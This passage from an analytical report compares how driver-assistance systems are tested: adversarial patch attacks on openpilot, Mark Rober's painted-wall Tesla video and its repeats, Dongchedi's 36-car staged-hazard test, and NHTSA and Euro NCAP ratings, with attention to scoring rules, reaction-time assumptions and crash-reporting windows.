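Under both attacks at once, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, while the driver, limits and emergency brake together prevented only 50% to 52%. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the emergency brake, which overrides the driver but can't return a car to its lane.

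The paper's table suggests that something else mattered more. With only the command limits added to the driver, prevented accidents fell from 83 in 120 runs to 46 (38%), and adding the brake after that raised prevention to at least 50%. The drop is too large to be chance, and the limits caused no such drop in either attack by itself. The driver steered in 32.5% of runs both with and without the limits, but was much less successful with them.

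The paper doesn't explain this. The emergency brake may still have interfered with the driver, but testing that would require running the driver and the brake without the command limits, which the researchers did not do. The results show that adding safeguards can make the outcome worse, but not that emergency braking was the cause.

### The driver as part of the metric

Sato and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the car left its lane within the driver's reaction time of 2.5 seconds. This takes a sideways shift of 0.735 metres on a motorway or 0.285 metres on a local road. Their attack succeeded in at least 97.5% of cases, in 0.9 seconds on average. Chen and colleagues let a simulated driver try to recover, and the driver prevented nearly half of the lane accidents, so their lane attack must have worked more slowly in many runs.

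The assumed reaction time has a large effect on the result:

| Driver's reaction time | Distance attack: accidents prevented | Lane attack: accidents prevented | Both attacks: accidents prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 53.3% | 77.5% | 70.8% |
| 2.5 s | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| 3.5 s | 41.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

Official tests don't settle which driver reaction time to use. In the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the tests that include manual braking apply the pedal one second after the warning. A tester who used that one-second delay for the lane attack would credit the driver with 29 percentage points more than Chen and colleagues did.

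Comma.ai's steering limits for openpilot rely on the driver reacting fast. The company's *Safety* page says that the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely, but the limits allow it to move a metre sideways in 0.9 seconds. That is enough to leave a motorway lane before a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react can prevent it.

Real drivers may also take much longer to respond than any value in the table. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* notes that response times in complex situations can reach tens of seconds. IIHS, the US insurers' research institute, reports in *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* that staying alert becomes harder as automation becomes more reliable. The simulated driver, by contrast, never looks away and responds to every trigger.

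That driver may also get better warnings than a real one would. Chen and colleagues changed openpilot's planned path but not the lane line positions it detected, so the lane departure warning still worked. In the Camry, the warning never sounded because it relied on the lane detection that the attack had corrupted.

Zhou and colleagues show how much an attack's measured success rate can depend on assumptions about the driver. Their simulated driver takes over if the altered part of the camera image looks suspicious on the display. At the most sensitive setting, the driver stopped every attack. At slightly less sensitive settings, the same attack succeeded 20.4% and then 82.6% of the time.

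### Three scores for the same run

Suppose the distance attack makes openpilot close in on a vehicle doing 30 mph, and the car's emergency brake prevents the collision. The attack fooled openpilot. Without help, the car would have crashed, as it did in every run without safeguards. But it didn't crash. All three statements are true, and each gives a different score when a tester applies it to the whole study:

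| Score | Distance attack | Lane attack | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main function fooled | 100% (assumed) | 100% (assumed) | 100% (assumed) |
| Accident with no safeguards | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Accident with emergency brake (own sensor), no driver | 0% | 59.2% | 58.3% |
| Accident with brake, command limits and driver | 0% | 46.7% | 48.3% |

In the example, the emergency brake prevents the crash, and on a real car that brake would be the carmaker's system. Reporting that openpilot withstood the attack would give comma.ai credit for Toyota's or Honda's work. It would also be wrong to report that the attack makes such a car crash.

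Switching off safeguards is a better way to measure their contributions than recording which ones activated. With everything switched on, the driver braked in 93% of the distance runs and the emergency brake activated in 83%, so both acted in at least three-quarters of them. Their contributions were not equal, however, because the emergency brake prevented every accident without the driver and the limits, while the driver and limits prevented only 45% without the brake.

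A score for how well a patch fools the main function is useful to developers who want to compare patches or repair a model, whether or not the car has a driver. *UniAda* (2026), for example, reports that its attack caused steering errors 2.9 to 8.6 degrees larger than those of its closest competitor on three end-to-end driving models. A brief error may have little effect on the car. Sato and colleagues calculated that fooling openpilot in a single frame could shift a car travelling at 45 mph by at most 0.3 millimetres to the side, because the software limits how fast the steering can turn.

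The most useful score for a driver assistance system is whether the car would have crashed without help, because it shows how much the system depends on an attentive driver. Testers need to report which help they removed. Testing openpilot alone requires removing both the driver's interventions and emergency braking, while testing a car whose driver is looking at a phone requires removing only the driver's interventions. Testers also need runs without an attack for comparison, since openpilot crashed in 10% of those.

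The actual crash rate is the right score for claims about accidents on the road, as long as testers publish the assumed reaction time with it. The rate depends partly on the simulated driver, and a real driver may do better or worse. It is also harder to interpret if the system disengages just before impact. Finally, it counts a slight bump the same as a crash at full speed, so it misses the benefit when emergency braking makes a crash less severe without preventing it.

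For a car without a driver, the main score should be the crash rate with all its own safeguards on. If a robotaxi's backup brake stops it in time, the test should count that as a success, because the operator is responsible for both the driving system and the brake. Switching the backup off is still a useful extra test, since it shows how often the car relies on it. But a robotaxi that stops in the middle of a junction at every patch would have a perfect crash score, so testers also need to measure whether it keeps driving properly. The closed-loop tests in *AD$^2$* partly measure this by scoring driving performance, including traffic violations.

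## The painted wall test of a Tesla and a LiDAR car

In March 2025, Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, released a video of a Tesla Model Y driving through a foam wall with a picture of the road on it. A Lexus with LiDAR stopped in front of the wall. Most academic tests used public models or open software, but Rober tested a production vehicle running Tesla's own software and counted a collision as a failure. The video is good evidence that this Model Y failed, but much weaker evidence that cars with LiDAR are safer than cars that rely on cameras.

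### Six scenarios for two cars

Rober chose a Tesla because it "famously only relies on simple cameras", as quoted by NDTV. He approached the wall at about 40 mph with Autopilot on, which controls the car's speed and keeps it in its lane. The other car was a prototype based on the Lexus RX, according to Popular Science's *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall*. Luminar, which makes LiDAR sensors, supplied it. Overclock3D's *YouTuber defeats Tesla Autopilot in cartoonish fashion* names a Volvo EX90 instead, probably by mistake, since InsideEVs also describes a Lexus.

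Overclock3D lists six scenarios, and ZME Science and TweakTown's *Tesla Autopilot crash test against wall painted to look like a road* report how the cars did in the individual tests:

| Scenario | Tesla Model Y on Autopilot | Lexus with LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Child-sized dummy standing in the road | Avoided | Avoided |
| Dummy running into the road | Avoided | Avoided |
| Dummy in artificial fog | Hit | Avoided |
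| Dummy in heavy artificial rain | Hit | Avoided |
| Dummy in front of bright headlights | Avoided | Avoided |
| Wall with a picture of the road | Hit | Avoided |

Each result is a single outcome from an unknown number of runs. Rober later released raw footage of the wall run, so viewers can check that Autopilot was on in that run, but they can't check the other five scenarios. The Lexus's software is also unclear. The car may have been driving itself, or a person may have been driving until an automatic brake took over.

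In the terms of the academic tests, the wall is a hiding attack that succeeded at the vehicle level. But there is no sign that Rober also drove the Tesla at a plain wall of the same size. Autopilot has hit large undisguised objects, including parked emergency vehicles and, in a fatal 2016 crash, a white truck trailer. The Model Y might therefore have hit a plain foam wall too, in which case the picture made no difference.

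### Comparing sensors by comparing cars

Rober attributes the Lexus's success to its LiDAR, which "detects a wall without seeing the image at all". LiDAR does work this way, since its laser pulses reflect off the wall whatever is printed on it. But the two cars also had different software and developers, and only one was a production vehicle. To measure what the LiDAR contributed, Rober would have needed to test the same car with and without its LiDAR data.

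None of the six scenarios tested for false alarms. A car that braked for every large cluster of laser returns would pass all six, but might be unusable in traffic. Repeating the fog and water runs with both cars but no dummy would have shown whether the Lexus had recognised an obstacle or simply stopped for the spray.

The scenarios also favoured LiDAR. Neither car had to read a speed limit or respond to a traffic light, which LiDAR cannot do alone. The Lexus detected the dummy in fog, but this result is hard to generalise. Wei and colleagues rate cameras and LiDAR as equally poor in fog, and a laser's performance depends on the thickness of the fog and the distance to the object.

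The fog and rain tests are more relevant to everyday driving than the wall, because every driver meets bad weather. PetaPixel's *Tesla Autopilot Car Drove Into a Giant Photo of a Road* (2025) questions whether anyone would put up a photo wall on a road. The wall still drew most of the attention, and later testers repeated that test.

### Autopilot or Full Self-Driving

Many of Rober's critics said he should have used Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced software, which also makes turns and responds to traffic lights. It cost $8,000 on top of the price of the car, according to Tangermann's *Tesla Fans Furious at Video of Tesla Crashing Into Wall*.

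Brad Templeton (2025) argued in a comment on his blog that nobody should expect a driver assistance system like Autopilot to handle such situations, and that Rober had therefore put a huge effort into testing "something that stopped mattering years ago". A reader had objected that vast numbers of older Teslas were still on the road.

Templeton and the reader disagree about what the test was for. Templeton is right if the question is how well the best camera-based system can drive, and the reader is right if the question is what might happen to people who own a Tesla with Autopilot. Rober's title, "Can You Fool A Self Driving Car?", left the test open to Templeton's objection. Hawkins (2025) pointed out in *Mark Rober’s Tesla video was more than a little weird* that neither vehicle was self-driving.

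Using FSD would not have changed that. Tesla's *Article 39*, a 2026 document supporting its application for approval in Europe, classifies FSD (Supervised) as a Level 2 system, like Autopilot, and says the driver remains fully responsible for supervising the road.

Only a test could show whether FSD would have stopped. Hawkins also argued that the choice of mode mattered little for a comparison of sensors, because FSD uses the same cameras as Autopilot, but the same cameras can supply data to a better detector. In the PaniCar study, extra training alone was enough to improve a detector.

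### A repeat with two other Teslas

Kyle Paul, another YouTube creator, ran that test within a week. He also addressed the complaint that Rober had not used Tesla's latest hardware, although he did so by changing several things at once. PetaPixel's *YouTuber Tests Whether Tesla Cybertruck is Fooled by Giant Photo* (2025) gives the cars as a 2022 Model Y and a 2025 Cybertruck, and CBT News and MotorBiscuit give further details:

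| | Model Y | Cybertruck |
|---|---|---|
| Driving computer | Hardware 3 | Hardware 4 |
| FSD version | 12.5.4.2 | 13.2.8 |
| Time of day | Earlier, in better light | Evening |
| Result | Paul had to brake on every run | Stopped by itself on both runs |

Paul measured failure differently from Rober. His wall was attached to a truck, and InsideEVs noted that driving through it would have wrecked the car. He therefore braked whenever the Model Y's display did not show the wall, and concluded that the car would "no doubt" have gone through.

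That is a prediction, since FSD might have braked a moment later. But Paul also drove slowly towards the wall, and Futurism quotes him as saying that the car detected it only when it was almost touching. At 40 mph, that would be far too late to stop.

The Model Y result largely answers the complaint that Rober should have used FSD, at least for cars with the older computer. InsideEVs noted that version 12.6 was available for Hardware 3, but thought the update should not make a significant difference in this test. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on the same car with 12.6.

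The Cybertruck result shows that a camera-based car can detect such a wall, but not why the Cybertruck succeeded. Its computer, cameras and software were all newer than the Model Y's, and a printed daytime scene probably stands out more against an evening sky. Paul could have narrowed down the explanation by driving the Model Y at the wall in the evening and the Cybertruck at midday.

Two successful stops are also little evidence of reliability, because by the usual one-sided 95% standard they are compatible with a car that stops only 22% of the time. Supercar Blondie's *Tesla fan recreates YouTuber’s Wile E. Coyote test* went much further and suggested that Hardware 4 was as good as LiDAR. As Carscoops noted, Paul did not test a dummy or rain, so he did not repeat two of the three scenarios in which Rober's Tesla had failed.

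### Clips at 39 and 42 mph

Rober's critics also pointed out that he switches on Autopilot at 39 mph in the YouTube video but at 42 mph in the raw footage he posted afterwards. According to a user quoted in Tesla North's *Busted* (2025), he is also much closer to the wall when he does so in the raw footage. The critics took these differences as evidence that he had staged the result.

Hawkins thought it obvious that a YouTube creator would film several takes. Viewers do not know how many Rober filmed or whether the Tesla stopped in any of them. Filming several is not misconduct, and repeated runs would have improved the test if Rober had published them all. Even if he did not choose which take to show, a single collision is compatible with a true collision rate as low as 5%.

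When Autopilot came on matters more than the three-mile-an-hour difference. A car doing 42 mph covers about 19 metres a second and needs about 29 metres to stop with hard braking (6 m/s²) or about 52 metres with gentle braking (3.4 m/s²). So it must start braking 1.6 to 2.8 seconds before it would otherwise hit the wall.

Hawkins says that Autopilot came on "a few seconds" before the crash. If it came on four seconds before, it had time to detect the wall and stop. With only two seconds, it had less than half a second to detect the wall before even hard braking would be too late. An exact time would settle how fair this run was. Paul's test runs with FSD make it less likely that late activation fully explains the crash, although he used different software.

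Electrek's *Tesla fans expose Tesla’s own shadiness in attempt to defend Autopilot crash* describes footage in which Rober tries to double-tap the control stalk, partly misses, then tries again and activates Autopilot. This contradicts some critics' claim that Autopilot was never on. Neither Autopilot nor the car's automatic emergency braking prevented the collision.

### Seventeen frames before impact

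The raw footage also shows Autopilot switching off just before the car hits the wall. Rober wrote that he was "not sure why it disengages 17 frames before hitting the wall", and that his feet were not touching the brake or the accelerator.

Whether Rober pressed the accelerator matters because doing so can override Autopilot's braking. Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* describes an earlier crash in which the driver did this and the car displayed the warning "Cruise control will not brake." Some Tesla supporters argued that Rober had switched Autopilot off by turning the steering wheel. His statement does not rule that out because it covers only the pedals.

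Whatever its cause, the disengagement came too late to explain the collision. The exact timing depends on the video's frame rate, so the table gives results for three common rates. The results are based on an assumed speed of 42 mph, and the last column is for hard braking from the moment Autopilot switched off.

| Frame rate | Time before impact | Distance to wall | Impact speed with hard braking |
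|---|---|---|---|
| 24 per second | 0.71 s | 13 m | 31 mph |
| 30 per second | 0.57 s | 11 m | 34 mph |
| 60 per second | 0.28 s | 5 m | 38 mph |

At any of these rates, the car would still have hit the wall. Autopilot was in control at the last point where braking could have prevented the collision, at least 1.6 seconds before impact, and it did not brake. The disengagement still matters because it could make a crash look as if the human had been driving.

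NHTSA had already seen this pattern in its investigation of Teslas that hit emergency vehicles. Electrek quotes the agency's finding that "on average in these crashes", Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact. Hawkins applies the finding to 16 crashes but leaves out "on average", although the interval could have been longer in some of them. He adds that NHTSA found no evidence that Tesla had designed Autopilot this way to avoid blame. An innocent explanation is that the software detects too late that it cannot handle the situation.

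### Five seconds or thirty

NHTSA and Tesla both count crashes that happen within a set time after the system switches off, though the two periods are very different. If they counted only crashes in which the system was on at the moment of impact, Rober's crash would be classed as human driving.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, requires companies to report certain crashes if the system was engaged at any time "from 30 seconds immediately prior to the commencement of the crash" until the crash ended. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts, so Rober's fumbled double-tap would have met this condition. NHTSA said in a May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), that it would keep the order in its current form and planned to write it into regulation.

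According to Boing Boing's *tesla autopilot involved in far more crashes than previously reported* (2022), NHTSA chose the length of the period partly to prevent manufacturers from hiding crashes by claiming that the software was off at the moment of impact.

Tesla said in its 2020 impact report that it counted any crash in which Autopilot had been deactivated within five seconds before impact. Its November 2025 wording for FSD, quoted in TechCrunch's *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* (2025), covers any crash in which FSD was on at any point in the last five seconds, and explicitly includes cases where the system "aborts on its own shortly before impact".

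| System switches off | On at impact? | Within Tesla's period? | Within NHTSA's period? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 seconds before impact | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 seconds before | No | Yes | Yes |
| 12 seconds before | No | No | Yes |
| 40 seconds before | No | No | No |

Seventeen frames is well within both periods, so the disengagement would not have kept Rober's crash out of either count. The crash might still have been left out, because hitting a foam wall might not meet the other conditions. For a Level 2 car, NHTSA requires a report only if the crash happens on a public road and also kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Tesla counts a "major collision" only if an airbag or a similar restraint deploys.

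The difference between the periods matters most when the driver takes over and still crashes. Koopman (2025) argues in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that people can need much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger, so Tesla's shorter period leaves out crashes to which FSD may have contributed. As a rough guide to the timescale, NHTSA's Autopilot investigation found that in 59 of 109 crashes with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those, more than ten seconds before.

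The longer period also includes crashes unrelated to the system. A driver might switch FSD off, drive normally for 25 seconds and then carelessly hit another car. Including such crashes is acceptable for a reporting rule, because investigators can examine the details later, but the fact that a crash falls within either period doesn't establish what caused it.

For a staged test, it makes more sense to consider which system was in control when the car last had a chance to stop. By that standard, Autopilot was driving Rober's Tesla, although Rober was still responsible for supervising it.

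Outsiders often cannot make this judgement about crashes on public roads. According to another Electrek article, Tesla files about 85% of the Level 2 crash reports under NHTSA's order and redacts the software version and the description of events in nearly all of them.

### Luminar and the Dawn Project

Luminar stood to gain from Rober's result. It supplied the Lexus, and Tesla North complained that the company's branding appeared throughout the video. Hawkins reports that Luminar had previously staged its own comparisons with Teslas, and that it promoted Rober's video on its website but later removed it. Kevin Paffrath, another YouTube creator, alleged that Luminar had paid Rober. In his notes to the video, Rober thanks the company for the use of the car but states that "no compensation was given".

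Borrowing the car gave Luminar a stake in how its sensor performed, though this doesn't prove bias. A commercial interest can affect which scenarios a tester chooses, how well engineers prepare one of the cars, and which takes end up in the video, but it cannot make a Tesla drive through a wall. The Lexus results and the overall comparison are therefore more open to doubt than the Tesla's collision.

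Some critics had interests too. According to Electrek, the claim that Autopilot was off originated with an account in a group that caters to committed Tesla investors. Paul, whom Supercar Blondie calls a Tesla fan, still published the Model Y's failure, which makes his result more convincing.

A similar dispute began in August 2022, when the Dawn Project, a campaign against FSD, released a video of Teslas running over child-sized dummies. Its founder, Dan O'Dowd, also runs Green Hills Software, a supplier to the car industry. Hetzner (2022), in *Elon Musk deploys team of lawyers to scrub damaging Tesla self-driving video*, reports that Tesla demanded the video's removal and accused the campaign of misusing and misrepresenting its technology.

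The main dispute was whether FSD had been active. Electrek had claimed that it was "never engaged", because FSD needs map data and the campaign had used a closed course. Tesla's lawyers relied on that claim. The Dawn Project responded with a sworn statement that it had activated FSD as the owner's manual instructed.

A continuous recording of the dashboard is stronger evidence than a sworn statement because viewers can check the driving mode for themselves. Rober's raw footage includes such a recording for one run. Electrek, which had doubted the Dawn Project's test in 2022, used that footage to defend Rober's test.

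## Thirty-six cars in staged hazards, and official pass or fail tests

In July 2025, four months after the painted wall video, the Chinese car information platform Dongchedi published a much larger test of production vehicles. Its drivers switched on driver assistance in 36 cars and approached stopped vehicles, roadworks, dummy children and a dummy boar. Most runs ended in failure, and two camera-only Teslas did best on the highway. The results are good evidence that these systems often fail in such situations, but they are too few to rank most of the cars.

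These were staged hazards, not crafted attacks, because nobody designed the stopped car's appearance to fool a detector. As with crafted attacks, the results depended on which cars Dongchedi included, how many runs it gave each one and what it counted as a failure. A sticker test has an obvious control, the same sign without the sticker. The closest equivalent here would be an attentive human driving through the same scenario, and there is no sign that Dongchedi tried this.

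### Cars, roads and scenarios

The cars were mainstream models on sale in China, from more than 20 brands, according to *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response* (Luo, 2025). Dongchedi does not appear to have chosen them by a formal rule, such as the sales ranking used in the four-car sign study. Some brands had several models in the test, so their averages depend partly on which models Dongchedi picked.

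Dongchedi closed a real highway for several days for its tests, and later two stretches of city road. Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* explains that some carmakers let certain functions run only on public roads, so a test track may not show what the full system can do. Using real roads also avoids the objection Tesla's supporters raised to the Dawn Project's closed course. In most highway scenarios, other vehicles drove alongside the test car, which limited its room to swerve.

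The scenarios below follow Electrek's order. The city results come mainly from Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands*, and the first highway result from Supercar Blondie's *Massive safety test of Chinese vehicles examined 36 cars*.

| Scenario | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Highway 1: vehicle ahead changes lane and reveals a stopped car | 86% failed |
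| Highway 2: roadworks with little warning | Tesla Model X failed |
| Highway 3: roadworks at night, truck partly in the lane | 47% passed |
| Highway 4: unlit car across two lanes at night | Many failed |
| Highway 5: vehicle joins and cuts across the lanes | Tesla Model 3 passed |
| Highway 6: boar runs across | Only the Model X passed |
| City 1: stopped vehicle hides an oncoming car at a roundabout | Xiaomi SU7 Ultra stopped at the entrance |
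| City 2: merge left through a line of cars | Six cars kept circling the roundabout |
| City 3: four children run out | 11 of 26 cars hit them |
| City 4: broken-down car with a warning triangle | No collisions |
| City 5: U-turn | Model 3 failed |
| City 6: car turns left into the lane ahead | Many did not give way |
| City 7: car reverses into the lane | Both Teslas clipped it |
| City 8: scooter changes lane | 62% failed |
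| City 9: left turn with a scooter and a pedestrian | Toyota bZ3X hit both |

### Reconciling 216 and 183

Electrek's headline mentions 216 crashes, which is 36 cars multiplied by six scenarios. ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* reports 183 highway runs, including 44 passes, so there were at most 139 crashes.

Damage explains some of the 33 missing runs. A Mercedes C-Class, for example, lost its radar sensor when it hit the boar. Electrek also says that Dongchedi ran only each brand's best car in some of the harder scenarios, such as the aggressive merge. That cannot have been a strict rule, because by Electrek's count both Teslas and two Aito models ran in all six scenarios.

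Twenty-six of the 36 cars took the city test. Nine scenarios each would make 234 runs, one more than ChinaEVHome counts.

| Test | Cars | Planned runs | Actual runs | Passes | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 36 | 216 | 183 | 44 | 24.0% |
| City | 26 | 234 | 233 | 103 | 44.2% |
| Both | 36 | 450 | 416 | 147 | 35.3% |

Luo reports an average pass rate of 35.74%, slightly above the 35.3% from pooling the runs, possibly because Luo averaged the scenarios' separate rates. Luo also says that each model took every scenario once, but this would have required 540 runs.

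The average pass rate is weighted toward city runs, which made up 56% of the total and were more often passes. Dropping weaker cars also raises the highway pass rate, which would have been 20% if the 33 missing runs had all been failures.

Another widely repeated figure, that 86% of the cars passed no more than two highway scenarios, is probably a mistake. Driving Enthusiast's *EPIC FAIL* (2025) reports this figure but also lists six cars that passed at least three, so the share can be at most 30 of the 36 cars, or 83%. The 86% matches the failure rate in the first scenario.

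### Collision avoidance as a pass rule

In the highway tests, a car seems to have passed if it avoided a collision. Outsiders can apply this criterion without seeing any software, and it covers the whole car, including automatic emergency braking. The test drivers supervised but were not supposed to intervene, so the tests show roughly what would happen with an inattentive driver.

Under this rule, a car that slows down but still crashes gets the same fail as one that never brakes. The Model 3 recognised the boar but failed because it did not slow down enough. Slowing from 120 to 20 km/h before impact removes about 97% of a car's kinetic energy and could easily save someone's life.

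A car can also avoid a collision by endangering others. Electrek noticed that many systems swerved before they braked, even with traffic beside them, and made neighbouring cars take evasive action. The swerving car might still pass if the other cars manage to avoid it. It would fail under a rule that also required it to stay in its lane or leave other vehicles enough room.

The city rule must have been different. Every car avoided a collision in the scenario with the broken-down car, yet Electrek lists that scenario among the Model 3's four failures. Another of those failures was an ordinary U-turn. Dongchedi apparently expected cars to complete some manoeuvres properly, which is sensible, because a car that gets stuck at a roundabout has not shown that it can drive through one. But it means the 24% and the 44% measure somewhat different things.

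The number of attempts is unclear too. Dongchedi said each car had one attempt per scenario, but at the roundabout entrance, the Model 3 drove into a lane for bicycles and pedestrians, then tried again and gave way correctly. Electrek does not list this scenario among the Model 3's failures, so one of the car's five passes out of nine may have come from a second attempt. If so, it passed four scenarios on the first attempt.

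### Different results within one brand

Cars from the same maker often scored differently on the highway. The table combines results from Electrek, Driving Enthusiast and Keran (2025), in *Real-World ADAS Tests On Chinese Highways And Urban Roads*.

| Maker | Highway scenarios passed |
|---|---|
| Tesla | Model 3: 5 of 6; Model X: 5 of 6 |
| Aito | M9: 3 of 6; M8: 1 of 6; M7: 2 of 5 |
| XPeng | G6: 3 of 6; P7+: none |
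| BYD | Denza Z9GT: 3 of 6; Seagull: 1 of 4 |

The two Teslas had equal totals but failed different scenarios. The Aito M9, which has the brand's most sophisticated system, failed the night-time truck scenario that the cheaper M7 passed.

The cars may have had different software, sensors or brakes, but chance could also explain much of this. If the M9 and M8 were equally good and shared four passes, they would still split them three to one, or more unevenly, at least half the time. Dongchedi could have checked how much chance mattered by driving one car through the same scenario ten times. Without such repeats, nobody can tell whether two models got different results because of the cars or because of chance.

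The two Teslas passed 10 of 12 highway runs (83%), while the other cars passed 34 of 171 (20%). Chance is a poor explanation for a gap this large. It is much less certain that a Tesla is better than the next-best car. If two equally good cars passed eight of twelve runs between them, one could easily pass five and the other three by chance.

The lead also depends on the scenarios. In the city, the Model X passed eight of nine scenarios, but the Model 3 passed only five, fewer than several Chinese cars. Great Wall's Wey Lanshan came third on the highway but among the last in the city. GAC Toyota publicised the bZ3X's seven passes out of nine in the city, where the car had done much better than on the highway.

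Electrek found less variation within brands in the city. Cars with similar systems tended to behave alike even across brands, and the Luxeed R7 and Avatr 12, which both use Huawei's software, placed second and third. A tester trying to cover the market might therefore do better to choose cars by software supplier than by brand.

### LiDAR on the car, truck in the lane

A Leapmotor C10 with LiDAR drove into the back of the mock truck at night, when LiDAR should have an advantage over cameras. Both Teslas avoided the truck using only cameras. This outcome is the reverse of the painted wall result, and it is just as hard to attribute to the sensors.

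A car with a sensor may still fail to detect an object or, as the sensor fusion tests showed, fail to act on the detection. Only the car's internal data could show whether the C10's LiDAR received too few returns from the truck, its software rejected the detection, or its planner treated the truck as out of the way because it was only partly in the lane.

In some other runs, detection was probably not the main problem. The Xiaomi SU7 indicated that its emergency braking had activated, then briefly stopped slowing down, braked again and crashed. Cars that swerved around an obstacle had usually detected something too, but lost time by steering first. Visor's *Someone conducted the mother of all self driving tech tests* makes a similar point about cars with expensive sensors that did not react at all.

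The test does not show that cameras are better than LiDAR either. Tesla has sold driver assistance since 2014, longer than some of its competitors have existed, and Electrek reports that Tesla also beat other camera-only systems in the city. That suggests the software mattered more than the sensor type. The test included no heavy rain or fog, where additional sensors could matter more.

The props could also have affected the comparison. Supercar Blondie describes the truck as foam, which normally reflects radar weakly. A car that relies heavily on radar might therefore detect a real truck more easily than the foam one, unless the prop had a reflective covering.

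### Speed, gaps and software versions

Bloggers, rather than carmakers, made most of the specific objections. ChinaEVHome reports complaints that Dongchedi had varied the speed and following distance from model to model, and suspicions that drivers had intervened. Luo adds allegations of blocked sensors. Electrek suggests that the two Teslas may have run different versions of FSD but doubts this would matter much. TechNode's *Tesla tops China state broadcaster driver assistance test* (2025) says only that the Model 3 used Tesla's Chinese version of FSD.

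The same car can pass a test at one speed and fail it at a higher one. Suppose the car ahead changes lane and reveals a stopped vehicle 70 metres away, and the test car immediately brakes hard, at 6 m/s². From 100 km/h it stops in about 64 metres and passes. From 120 km/h it needs about 93 metres, so it hits the stopped vehicle at nearly 60 km/h.

The following distance is harder to judge. Dongchedi's test driver often remarked that cars were following too closely. If the system set the gap, leaving itself too little time to react, that should count as part of its result. But if the tester set a shorter gap for one car than for another, the comparison is unfair.

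Few carmakers objected publicly. HIMA, the Huawei-backed alliance whose brands include Aito and Luxeed, declined to comment, and NIO, XPeng and Li Auto had said nothing when ChinaEVHome's *Tesla Responds to Dongchedi Test* (2025) appeared. Their silence does not prove that they accepted the method. *Geely, Great Wall, and Aito Question Battery Life Tests* (Zhang, 2023) reports that three carmakers had earlier disputed Dongchedi's winter battery tests as unequal. Tesla's vice president Grace Tao said the company did not care about rankings, although Elon Musk had already promoted them.

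Dongchedi replied that it had tested all the cars under standardised conditions and that the results applied only to these scenarios. It said it had meant to teach the public about the limits of driver assistance, not to rank brands. According to KrASIA's *Dongchedi defends assisted driving tests*, it also complained that people had misused its videos to spread false claims.

That is a good defence of the educational message, which needs only frequent failures across many cars, but it is weaker for the published tables, which list passes by model and so invite a ranking. Li Nan, a former executive at the phone maker Meizu, argued that nobody can control every variable on a real road and that "unfair" tests may reflect actual use better. Varied conditions do make an average over many runs more realistic. But with only one run per car, readers can't tell whether a car failed because it was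 worse or because its approach to the hazard was harder.

The state broadcaster's role is also unclear. CCTV News first presented the videos as a joint project with Dongchedi, then removed the reference to the partnership from its post. This uncertainty is a reason not to treat the results as an official assessment.

### What NHTSA's pass means

NHTSA's official tests have a similar pass or fail format but cover a much narrower subject. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle* reports that the 2026 Model Y passed four new driver assistance tests. These check whether the car brakes for pedestrians, helps to keep its lane, warns about vehicles in the blind spot, and intervenes to avoid them. The car also passed the four older tests.

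The eight tests measure success at different levels. Forward collision warning, lane departure warning and blind spot warning are function-level tests, because the car only has to alert the driver. Crash imminent braking and pedestrian emergency braking require the car itself to slow down, so they are vehicle-level tests. None of the eight measures how well Autopilot or FSD drives through a roundabout or around roadworks, though a buyer who read only that the Model Y had passed the "Advanced Driver Assistance System" tests might assume that they do.

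The result applies only to Model Ys built on or after 12 November 2025. The build date identifies the car more precisely than the model name alone, but a later software update could still change how it behaves. The announcement omits who chose the car and how many runs each test involved. It also lists no cars that failed, so being the first to pass does not show that the Model Y is better than its competitors, which NHTSA may not have assessed yet.

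### A grade that includes the driver

Euro NCAP, the European safety rating organisation, gives grades instead. It tested nine cars for *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025) and scored each in two categories. Safety Backup covers collision avoidance, the car's response to a blocked sensor or camera, and whether the car stops safely when the driver becomes unresponsive. Assistance Competence covers speed control, speed limit detection, and how well the system keeps the driver involved, including whether its name and advertising are honest.

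The Tesla Model S shows how much the scoring rule matters. It had the highest Safety Backup score of the nine cars, 94%, and by far the lowest Assistance Competence score, 30%. Euro NCAP criticised the name Autopilot and the way the system resists a driver's steering and then switches off. The car's official grade was only "Moderate". Even with the two scores weighted equally, its average of 62% was the lowest of the nine. Under a rule that counts only collisions, like the one in Dongchedi's highway test, it might have come first.

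Both approaches are defensible. Someone who wants to know whether the car will hit a stopped vehicle should look at Safety Backup. But a driver who believes that Autopilot needs no supervision may be more likely to need that backup, so the quality of the driver's information also affects safety.

| | Dongchedi | NHTSA | Euro NCAP, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the cars | Dongchedi | Not stated in the announcement | Not stated in the announcement |
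| Runs per test | Usually one | Not stated | Not stated |
| Result | Pass or fail; mainly collision avoidance on the highway | Pass or fail in eight tests | Grade from two scores |
| Adversarial condition | None; staged hazards | None mentioned | Blocked sensor or camera |

Euro NCAP's blocked sensor check comes closest to an adversarial condition. It tests whether the car responds safely when it loses a sensor's data. An altered sign is a different problem, because the camera still works normally and the software may receive no indication of an error. Neither announcement mentions altered signs, projected images or laser interference, so a good result would not rule out the weakness that stickers exposed in one of the four production vehicles.

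### Published scenarios and surprises

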